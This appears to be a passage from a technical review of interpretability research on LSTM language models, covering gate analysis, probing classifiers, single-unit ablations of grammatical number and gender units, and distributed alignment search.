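Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. Both texts contain long-range dependencies that are easy to see. An opening quotation mark or bracket needs a closing one, and a line of the novel ends about every 70 characters.

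Several cells tracked these features. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or within the brackets after an "if". The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage, although training carried error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learned from shorter passages and generalised, much as Fan and colleagues' networks later learned long delays with the help of short ones.

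The network's predictions also showed that it remembered open brackets, because it predicted the closing braces of code better than a model that saw only the last 20 characters, even when the opening brace was much further back. But Karpathy and colleagues did not disable or edit any cell, so they could not show that the cells they found supplied this memory. Their best networks had hundreds of cells each, and other cells may have carried the same information. A cell that is on inside quotation marks could also be a unit that controls gates, keeping other cells from changing until the quotation ends.

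### What a forget gate near 1 reveals

Karpathy and colleagues also counted how often each gate was almost fully open (above 0.9) or almost shut (below 0.1). Several forget gates were above 0.9 nearly all the time, and Karpathy and colleagues described the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was shut so consistently that its cell ignored the past. The researchers could not explain why most gates in the first layer stayed between the two thresholds.

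A forget gate near 1 shows that a cell keeps most of its old value, but not what that value represents. The cell may store a single item if its input gate opens once and then closes, or count characters if its input gate lets in a small amount at every step. If the input gate never opens, the cell holds nothing about the text.

The threshold of 0.9 is also too low to identify long memories. Over 230 characters, a gate at 0.9 leaves less than a ten-billionth of a value, and one at 0.99 leaves about 10 percent. Keeping half of the value requires a gate of about 0.997. Counting the time above a threshold can also hide brief but important closures. If a line-length cell resets by closing its forget gate at each line break, the gate closes for one character in 70. It would be open almost 99 percent of the time, so the count would make it look much like a gate that is always open.

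Forget gates well below 1 do not rule out long storage either. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) examined an LSTM that classified radio signals, and took the lack of forget gates above 0.9 in its first layer as confirmation that the cells did not store information for long. But a cell can keep a value by rewriting it. Suppose its forget and input gates stay at 0.5, its output gate is at 1, and its candidate is $\tanh(5h_{t-1})$. If the cell state is 1, the hidden state is 0.76 and the next candidate is 0.999, so

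$$c_t = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.999 \approx 1.$$

A cell that starts at −1 also stays near −1. It can hold either value indefinitely if no other input disturbs it, even though its forget gate would normally halve the stored value at every step.

For this reason, it helps to record how much the state changes as well as what the gates do. In 2026 experiments, Fan and colleagues measured the distance between successive hidden states. In an LSTM that learned their task, forget gate values rose at filler symbols, and the hidden state came to move less there than at informative symbols. In a GRU that learned it, movement at filler symbols first increased, then fell sharply at about the time the network began to succeed. For an LSTM, the movement of the cell state would measure retention more directly, because the hidden state also changes whenever the output gate does.

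In *Persistence pays off*, Salton and Kelleher (2018) proposed that information is important in proportion to how long an LSTM's gates keep it. Their language model averages all earlier hidden states in a sentence and combines the average with the current state to predict the next word. Anything that stays in the hidden state for three steps therefore enters the average three times. The model reached a perplexity of 69.9 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 70.1 for an earlier model that learned which past states to consult. The earlier model did better on WikiText-2, a larger collection, with 69.7 against 71.3.

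These results show that a simple average of past states can be about as useful as a learned selection. They are weak evidence about gating, because Salton and Kelleher measured no gates and their illustration of persistence uses hypothetical values. An average could help even if the gates kept nothing, since it brings back words the LSTM has already lost.

### Training a probe on the hidden state

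Looking at cells one at a time misses information spread over many of them. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) therefore trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on whole hidden states. They studied GRUs with 15 units that read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and computed the answer.

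A network could use what Hupkes and colleagues called the recursive strategy, working out each bracket separately and storing the unfinished results. It could instead use a cumulative strategy, keeping a running total and tracking whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in this expression, a recursive network should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket so far, while a cumulative network should hold 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

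To compare the strategies, Hupkes and colleagues ran the trained network on many expressions and recorded its hidden state after every symbol. They trained one linear probe to predict, from each state, the number that the cumulative strategy would give at that point, and another to do the same for the recursive strategy. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Both probes had the same form and read the same states, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

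The network had learned something close to a running total, but did not follow the cumulative strategy exactly. A running total should stay constant between numbers and jump at each one, but the value the probe decoded changed gradually at every symbol. The cumulative account also fitted poorly for expressions with brackets nested to the right, as in the example above.

A probe's weights don't always show where a network holds information. In a doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), Hupkes trained probes to detect whether the current symbol was inside a bracket that followed a minus sign. The probes had large weights on several units. But when Hupkes set all but one unit's weight to zero, accuracy was almost perfect in both the best GRU and the best LSTM.

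Information in a unit may also have little effect on the output. In the 2017 paper's GRU, one unit changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but the output layer gave it almost no weight. The unit could still influence later steps through its connections to other units, but its activity alone cannot show whether it does.

### Probes on gates

Hupkes and colleagues did not probe gates in 2017, and warned that doing so would need care. The output layer reads the hidden state linearly, so a linear probe is a natural choice for the hidden state. But gates act by multiplication, and a probe complex enough to account for this might infer features the network never uses.

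Hupkes later probed the gates of the best GRU. The probes could decode whether the current symbol was inside brackets preceded by a minus sign, and how many brackets had yet to close. They were less accurate at decoding whether the network should add or subtract, and could barely recover the running total. This is consistent with the state holding the total and the gates responding to the structure of the expression. No single gate predicted the bracket feature well, unlike the single unit in the hidden state. Hupkes points out that each gate affects only one unit, so information that should influence the whole layer has to reach many gates.

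In a language model, gates carried much more of the content. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units makes a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them. Such a noun is an attractor if its number differs from the subject's, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are". Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on each kind of recorded value to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They tested each probe on sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form and on sentences where it preferred the wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

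| Recorded value | First layer, model correct | First layer, model wrong | Second layer, model correct | Second layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

In the second layer, the gates predicted the verb's number almost as well as the cell state did. But gates can't store information, because the network recomputes them at every step. It does so partly from the previous hidden state, so the gates can reflect whatever information that state contains.

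This trace may have no bearing on what the gate does. Suppose a forget gate receives a summed input of 4.6 plus 0.05 times the hidden state of a unit that stores a number as 0.76 or −0.76. The gate's value is then 0.9904 or 0.9897, and a probe could recover the stored number perfectly from this difference. Over 50 steps, however, the gate would keep nearly the same share of a cell's content in both cases, 62 percent and 59 percent. To find out what a gate responds to, a researcher should compare how much it changes between phases of the task with how much it changes between stored values, neither of which probe accuracy measures.

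### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe may compute the answer itself from other information in the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so the probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

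A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the random control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so the extra capacity added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, and recommend probes with high selectivity. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second gave higher selectivity. The probe may have done well on the first layer because individual words were easier to recognise there.

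Other researchers dispute that a high control score is a fault. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that knowing a language involves memorisation as well as rules, and that a simple probe is more likely to miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own learning. If the state identifies a word, a probe can attach any label to it. Similarly, in a memory task where a network stores one of ten digits, a probe can learn a random division of the digits into two groups because the digit is in the state.

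An untrained network of the same design is often a better baseline for memory. Its gates are near 0.5, so a stored value fades within a few steps, but a probe may still read what remains, as in the hand-worked cell. If a probe is equally accurate on the trained and untrained networks, its accuracy is not evidence that training produced a store. A linear probe has the further advantage that it reads the hidden state through a weighted sum, much as the LSTM's own gates do, but it can miss items that a network stores in a nonlinear code.

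The choice of probe also affects how a network's mistakes are interpreted. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained an LSTM to restore missing word endings in Basque. Probes could largely recover the grammatical information needed for the right ending even when the network chose the wrong one. The network may have failed to use information it had. But these probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed something that the network had not.

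### Following number information through a sentence

Giulianelli and colleagues first trained one probe on all the words of a sentence. It decoded the subject's number well at the subject and the verb but less well in between. Since the network usually produced the right verb form, it must have kept the number through those words in some form. They therefore trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at every other position. If the network stores the number in one stable form, a probe trained at one position should also work at the others.

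The test sentences had the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the model chose the right verb form, a probe trained at any step from 1 to 5 worked almost as well at the others, including those after the attractor. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other steps. The network appears to convert the subject's grammatical number from a short-lived form into a stable one that lasts until the verb. This transfer between steps is better evidence of storage than high accuracy at any single step, because separate probes trained at each step could each find a different trace of the number.

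In sentences that the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor appeared, and it fell below 50 percent after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the state no longer contained the information. But with only two possible answers, accuracy below 50 percent means that the probe predicted the opposite number more often than the right one. The attractor's number may have replaced the subject's, which would mean that the network failed to protect the stored number rather than simply losing it.

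To test whether the network used the information the probes had decoded, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject and applied the probes to the hidden and cell states of both layers. They compared each prediction with the verb's true number and shifted the states slightly to reduce the probe's error. The network then processed the rest of the sentence without further changes.

After the correction, the model's accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions of them. The test set was small, so these gains amount to about 3 of the 41 ordinary sentences and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. The correction also used the true answer, which the model would not have had. Even so, its effect lasted, and probes remained more accurate at later steps, including probes of the gates, which the experimenters had not altered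 directly.

The probes had therefore found directions in the state that could influence the later choice of verb. But the correction changed the hidden and cell states together, so it does not show which of them carried the number forward. Changing only the cell state would be a more specific test, because the network carries the cell state over to the next step but computes a new hidden state.

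## Removing single units from language models

Giulianelli and colleagues had corrected the states of whole layers in a published language model. Lakretz and colleagues disabled one unit at a time in the same model and found two that store grammatical number and a third that appears to control their gates. This is the clearest split between storage and gate control yet reported in an LSTM language model, though the evidence for storage is much stronger than the evidence for control.

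### Two units that carry number

Gulordava and colleagues had trained the network to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 50,000 words, without training it specifically on agreement. Units 1 to 650 are in the first of its two layers, and units 651 to 1300 are in the second.

To test agreement, Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of template and grammatical number. Some sentences had only adverbs between the subject and verb, while others had a second noun there, sometimes an attractor of the opposite number. The network read each sentence up to the verb and was scored as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

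Lakretz and colleagues then repeated the tests once for each of the 1,300 units, with only that unit's activity fixed at zero. Only two of these removals consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the sentences with attractors. A dash in the table marks a fall of less than 10 percent.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
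| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |

Removing unit 776 harmed performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 harmed it only on those with singular subjects. This is a double dissociation between two stored values, plural and singular, not between storage and gating.

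Without the templates, a researcher would have missed the singular unit, 988. On natural sentences from an earlier study by Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing 988 had no comparable effect.

In the table, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on sentences like "the boys near the cars greet". This result is harder to explain than the others because both nouns are plural, so a network that no longer stored the subject's number could still get the verb right from the nearest noun. Each number unit takes in a value only when the subject has the matching number, so an inactive 776 normally accompanies a singular subject. Fixing 776 at zero may therefore supply evidence for the singular as well as removing evidence for the plural.

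### The gates from subject to verb

Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates and cell states of the two units, averaged over all the sentences of each kind. In sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", the singular unit, 988, behaves as follows:

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | shut, which clears old content | open | becomes negative |
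| near | open | partly open | negative |
| the | open | shut | negative |
| cars | open | shut | negative, below −1 |

The output gate of unit 988 is open after "cars", when the network has to predict the verb. The unit's connections to singular verbs in the output layer have negative weights, so its negative value makes those verbs more probable. When the subject is "boys", the input gate of 988 stays shut, and unit 776 stores the subject's number in the same way.

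The input gate closes one word later than ideal. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this helps with compound nouns, such as "school buses", whose number appears on the second noun. The delay may also strengthen the memory. A candidate value lies between −1 and 1, so a single write into an empty cell can't take it below −1. If the forget gate fully clears the cell at "boy", the cell can go below −1 only if the unit writes to it again, and the only later word where the input gate is noticeably open is "near".

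These recordings fit the ablation results. Unit 988 carries the number past the attractor, and removing the unit makes the network fail when an attractor is present.

### Units that follow the most recent noun

Removing any single unit did little harm to the network's performance on simple sentences such as "the boy greets", so the network must also represent number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the cell states of all units except 776 and 988. They trained it to predict the subject's number when the subject appeared, then tested it at every later word in sentences with an attractor.

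They scored the probe by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the probe ranks every plural case above every singular one, 0.5 if its ranking is random and 0 if the order is exactly reversed. The AUC stayed fairly high up to the article before the attractor, then fell to zero around the attractor. A score of zero means that the other units now carried the attractor's number in the same code they had used for the subject's. If the information had simply faded, the score would have been near 0.5. Probes trained on unit 776 or unit 988 alone remained accurate throughout.

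Ten individual units in the second layer showed this switch. Like the two long-range units, they also connected differently to singular and plural verbs. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten units did. The network therefore has a short-range code, which holds the number of the latest noun, and a long-range code, which holds the subject's number until the verb.

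This finding may explain why probe accuracy fell below 50 percent after the attractor in the sentences that Giulianelli and colleagues' model got wrong. A probe of a whole layer may mostly read the short-range code, which would give the attractor's number even if the long-range units still held the subject's. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the network gave the wrong verb a higher probability, and they suggest that the short-range units had interfered. In such cases the network would have kept the subject's number in memory and failed only when it combined the two codes at the output.

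### How unit 1150 came to light

"Boy" and "cars" are both nouns, but the long-range units have to store the number of "boy" and ignore that of "cars", so their gates need information about sentence structure. To find units that carry this information, Lakretz and colleagues used syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers", then drops to 2 at "are".

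Depth usually increases with a word's position, so a probe could predict depth from position alone. To prevent this, Lakretz and colleagues chose 4,033 words spread evenly across all combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. A linear regression on the hidden states of all units then explained 85 percent of the variance in depth. Lakretz and colleagues used the term "syntax units" for a small group of units with weights more than three standard deviations from the average.

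In one of these, unit 1150, activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped abruptly afterwards. This pattern held when adverbs, an attractor or another verb separated the two, and even when two extra nouns and two extra verbs did.

Lakretz and colleagues then examined the connections from this unit to the gates of the number units. In an LSTM, the forget gate of unit 988 is

$$f_{988,t} = \sigma\Big(U^f_{988,1150}\, h_{1150,t-1} + \sum_{j \neq 1150} U^f_{988,j}\, h_{j,t-1} + W^f_{988}\, x_t + b^f_{988}\Big).$$

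The first term is unit 1150's contribution, which depends on the unit's activity one word earlier. To compare such contributions, Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each connection's weight by the sending unit's highest activity in the attractor sentences. They expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average across connections.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 (plural) | To unit 988 (singular) |
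|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

No other unit had stronger connections to the number units' gates than unit 1150. While unit 1150 is positive, from subject to verb, it pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored and take in nothing new. Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag". When the unit turns negative at the end of that span, it pushes the gates the other way, which they call an "update flag".

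The number units, 776 and 988, store content but also influence each other's gates. The weights between them are positive, and their activity is negative while they store a number, so each tends to lower the other's input and forget gates. Lakretz and colleagues interpret this as mutual inhibition that helps the network settle on one number.

### Testing the case for gate control

Lakretz and colleagues inferred the two flags from weights and recorded activity. They did not cut the connections from unit 1150 to test whether the number units would lose their content.

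A gate responds to the sum of all its inputs, so a large z-score for one connection does not establish that the connection determines what the gate does. If the contributions of the other 649 units in the layer had the same spread and random signs, their total would typically be about 25 standard deviations ($\sqrt{649} \approx 25$), more than any contribution from unit 1150. The actual total is probably smaller, since few units reach their highest activity at the same moment, but the z-scores can't show whether unit 1150 outweighs it.

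The published activity traces also average singular and plural sentences together, so they can't show whether the activity is the same for both, as a gating signal should be. Unit 1150's connections to the output layer don't distinguish singular from plural verbs, which suggests that it carries no number information to the output, but its activity could still differ between singular and plural sentences.

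Ablation gives only indirect support. When Lakretz and colleagues removed all the syntax units together, accuracy fell significantly more than in 1,000 removals of random groups of the same size, both on natural sentences and on three of the four tests with attractors. The result on the fourth test, which used sentences like "the boys near the car greet", was borderline (p = 0.052). But unit 1150 was only one member of the group, and the other members, which had no clear connection to the number units, may have helped with agreement in some other way.

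Unit 1150 was also among the 1,300 units that Lakretz and colleagues removed one at a time, and accuracy did not fall to chance without it. If it alone controlled the gates of both number units, we would expect its loss to harm singular and plural subjects alike. Other units may do the same work, or the gates' biases may be enough to keep them near their correct values. The sentences may also be too short to reveal the damage. In "the boy near the cars greets", the network has to store the subject's number for only three words. A forget gate that dropped from 0.99 to 0.9 would still preserve 73 percent of it over those three words, but only 12 percent over 20 words. Removing unit 1150 and testing the network on sentences of increasing length would therefore be more sensitive. Recording the number units' gates after the removal would also be more sensitive, because the gates could change considerably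 before the network chose a wrong verb.

Fixing a unit's output at zero also does several kinds of damage at once. The output layer no longer receives the unit's output, and neither do the gates and candidates of any unit in its layer, including its own. The unit's cell may still store a value, but nothing else can use it. Removing unit 776 might do harm because the output layer loses the plural signal, because unit 988 loses an input to its gates, or both. Cutting only unit 776's connections to the output layer, and then only those to other units, would distinguish these possibilities.

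The following interventions would separate unit 1150's effect on the gates from its other effects. Each takes place while the network reads "near the cars". "The four gates" are the input and forget gates of units 776 and 988.

| Intervention | Expected result if unit 1150 protects the number through the four gates |
|---|---|
| Replace its contribution to the four gates with the negative one from the end of a dependency, and leave its other connections alone | The number units take in the number of "cars", and the network prefers "greet" |
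| Fix its output at zero everywhere, but hold the four gates at their normal values | Agreement is unharmed |
| Leave it alone, but set the four gates to the values they have when a plural subject arrives | The same error as in the first row |
| Leave it and the gates alone, but replace the cell states of 776 and 988 with those from "the boys near the cars" | The network prefers "greet", and unit 1150 does not change |

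If agreement still failed in the second intervention, with the four gates held at their normal values, unit 1150 would have to contribute other than through those gates, whatever its weights suggest.

### Storage in twenty Italian networks

Networks that start from different random weights can end up organised differently. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) therefore examined an Italian network with the same design and trained 19 more that differed only in their starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much removing each one alone harmed agreement, then removed the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten.

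For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units brought average accuracy down to chance, and removing fewer than four was enough to do so in every network. With more units removed, average accuracy fell to around 10 percent because the networks usually predicted a singular verb instead of guessing. Lakretz and colleagues describe this as a default. A network with such a default needs to store a signal only for plural subjects, since without one it already predicts the right verb for singular subjects.

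In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as in English, with the input gate open at the subject and shut afterwards, and the forget gate open until the verb. In seven networks this unit represented singular and plural by values of opposite sign, while in the others it became active for only one of the two. The networks stored grammatical gender separately, also in a few units. Removing three units reduced correct agreement between a noun and a later adjective to 56 percent for masculine nouns and 52 percent for feminine ones.

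These results replicate only the storage half of the English circuit. Lakretz and colleagues did not look for the control half, the syntax units, in Italian because they lacked the necessary resources. They argued that similar units must exist, since the networks handle long-distance agreement correctly. The number units' gates do need a signal that reflects sentence structure, but that signal could come from a single unit, as it may in English, or from hundreds together.

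### One store and two subjects

If so few units carry number over a distance, a network should do poorly when it has to store the number of two nouns at once. The Italian equivalent of "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids" requires this, because the network has to keep the number of "son" until "avoids" and that of "girl" until "loves". In "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the first dependency ends before the second begins, so one store is enough.

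As Lakretz and colleagues predicted, the network failed on the inner verb of the first kind of sentence, choosing the wrong form more often than the right one when the two subjects differed in number. It made far fewer errors on the outer verb, although that verb was further from its subject. Accuracy was almost perfect when one dependency followed the other. When the inner subject came directly before its verb, accuracy was above chance, presumably because the short-range units could supply the number.

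The activity of the main number unit explains these results. In the nested sentences, it held the outer subject's number up to the outer verb, even while the network processed an inner subject and verb with the opposite number. In the sentences with "says", it returned to its baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. The two kinds of sentence are almost identical up to the second verb and differ only in whether the first subject's verb is still to come. The unit's gates therefore respond to sentence structure regardless of the subjects' number, and the stored value varies independently. This is better evidence that structure controls the gates than the original attractor sentences provide, but it doesn't show which units control them.

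Another possible explanation, besides limited storage, is that the network may have had too few examples to learn from, since such nested sentences are rare in ordinary text. Opening the number unit's gates by hand at the inner subject could help decide between the two. The unit would then replace the outer number with the inner one. If limited storage is the cause, the network should get the inner verb right and the outer verb wrong.

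Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 native speakers of Italian, who read sentences one word at a time, at two words per second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Their pattern of errors resembled the network's, including more trouble with the inner verb, but they stayed above chance where the network fell below it. The two measures differ slightly, because the network's errors were wrong predictions and the participants' were missed violations. The similarity is compatible with people having a small store for agreement, but other limits on understanding nested sentences could also produce it.

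### Gender units in French

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, repeated the approach with eight French networks, again with 1,300 units each. They tested gender agreement between a noun and a later adjective or participle, with up to 11 words in between. In *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), for example, the adjective has to match the feminine "dress", not the masculine "bag".

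In each network, Sukumaran and colleagues found one to five units whose removal significantly reduced accuracy, by more than 40 percent in some constructions with an attractor. The critical gender units mattered for both adjectives and participles, so they don't seem to be tied to one construction. In the network they describe most fully, removing unit 1098 disrupted gender agreement in general, while removing unit 870 disrupted it only for plural nouns.

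The damage mostly affected agreement with feminine nouns and left agreement with masculine nouns largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default and is represented diffusely in the network's weights. The same explanation fits the singular in the Italian networks. It also limits what ablation can show about storage, since a default value may have no unit whose removal would erase it.

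A third unit in the same French network, unit 958, may help control gates. Removing it reduced accuracy when an attractor was present or the distance was long, and its activity separated the genders less clearly than the gender units' activity did. Both results would be expected of a unit that protects a memory without storing it. Removing it alone had a clear effect, unlike removing unit 1150 in the English network. But Sukumaran and colleagues did not report its connections to the gender units' gates, so it may support agreement in another way, for example by storing information about the sentence that the output layer uses directly. They listed no such unit for six of the eight networks, so single units for control are not well replicated, unlike single units for storage.

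### When removing one unit changes nothing

A single-unit ablation can miss any function that several units share. Suppose three units each add 2 to the score of the right verb form, and the rest of the network favours the wrong form by 1.5. The right form then leads by 4.5. Removing one unit reduces the lead to 2.5 and removing two reduces it to 0.5, so the network chooses the wrong form only when all three are removed. Removing the units one at a time would therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but measuring the lead would reveal each unit's contribution.

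Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that units can be redundant in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Transformers don't carry a state from word to word in the way an LSTM does, so these studies don't show how recurrent networks store information, but the same reasoning about removing units applies. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified four critical neurons in each of two small versions of Meta's Llama model. Disabling any one, two or three of them did mild damage, but disabling all four increased perplexity by five to six orders of magnitude.

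Redundancy can vary between groups of neurons in the same study. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined small groups of neurons that are sufficient for a particular behaviour. It disabled almost all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to isolate a group, then removed members of the group. It measured the change in next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. Removing any one neuron from a six-neuron group labelled "an + vowel" gave a divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07, even when it was the neuron with the strongest effect by itself. In a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

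Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the same kind of agreement as Lakretz and colleagues, in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama. They looked for a set of neurons that passed two tests. The model should still prefer the right verb form when every other neuron is fixed at its average activity, and it should lose this preference when only the chosen neurons are fixed at their averages. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. This number isn't directly comparable with the two number units of the English LSTM, because Arora and colleagues counted the neurons that together account for the model's preference, whereas Lakretz and colleagues counted those that the network can't do without. The LSTM circuit would also be larger if it included the short-range units, the syntax units and everything that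 drives them.

Arora and colleagues also found individual neurons with large effects. On questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, changing one neuron's activity made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases. Sparse and redundant coding evidently coexist in one model, so finding one of them in a particular task is little evidence that another task uses it too.

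They preferred setting a unit to its average activity over setting it to zero, because zero can put a model in an unfamiliar state. But for a unit that encodes grammatical number, the average is no more neutral than zero. If the unit is at −0.8 for singular subjects and 0 for plural ones, zero signals a plural and the average of −0.4 is a weak singular signal. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying in the unit's value from another sentence.

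A model may need the information that several units share even when it can do without any one of them. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a transformer whose feed-forward units perform explicit logical operations, such as "A and not B". Some of these units were easy to interpret but individually redundant, but the model did use the features they tracked. Disabling a direction in the network's activity, as Saha and colleagues did in recurrent networks, can reveal such a dependence when removing units one at a time does not.

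Redundancy is a separate issue from whether each unit has a clear meaning. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, that most neurons have a clear meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL had one main meaning.

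If this is right, units such as 776 and 988 look less exceptional, and inspecting single units is a more promising starting point than many researchers had assumed. But the estimate depends on what counts as one meaning. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that came to respond to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", and recommends describing a neuron with two or three meanings as having "a few grouped meanings". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still seem to mix concepts. Nanda also pointed out that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it.

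Lakretz and colleagues tested the number units on agreement. Their results show that the network needs unit 988 to carry a singular subject's number, but the unit may also have other functions. Measuring how its removal affects predictions throughout ordinary text would show how specialised it is.

A neuron can also have a clear meaning without being necessary. Dozens of units could each signal that a subject's verb has not yet appeared, without any one of them being essential. Such a network would divide storage from gate control, but removing units one at a time would reveal only the storage. Testing every pair of units in the second layer of the English LSTM would take 210,925 ablations, and there are far more larger groups. Ranking units by their individual effects, as in the Italian study, would not narrow the search, because units that can replace one another may all rank low. It would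 be better to start from the weights. An experimenter could remove unit 1150, then the unit with the next strongest connections to the number units' gates, and so on, recording the gates after each removal until they no longer stay shut at the attractor.

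## Editing stored contents in small networks and game-playing agents

Removing a unit can show that a network needs it, but not what the unit stored. Editing a memory is a stricter test, because the experimenter predicts a specific new output that damage alone would almost never produce.

Before editing a stored item, the experimenter has to locate it, and it may lie along a direction that combines many units. Researchers have searched for such directions in networks that copy and count. In an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers could read and edit plans in single channels.

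### Swapping directions instead of units

An ordinary interchange intervention copies the activity of chosen units from a source run into a base run. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, extended it to directions with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The experimenter rotates the state vector, so that each new coordinate can combine many units, copies some of the new coordinates from the source, and rotates the result back:

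$$\hat{h} = R^\top\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $R$ is the rotation matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each of the others. If $R = I$, the formula describes an ordinary swap of units.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), copying the value of $x_1$ from the source to the base should change the output to yes.

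| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |
| Base with $h_1$ copied from source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | no |
| Base with first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

Neither unit holds the first input by itself, so swapping one unit gives the wrong answer. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees puts each input on its own coordinate.

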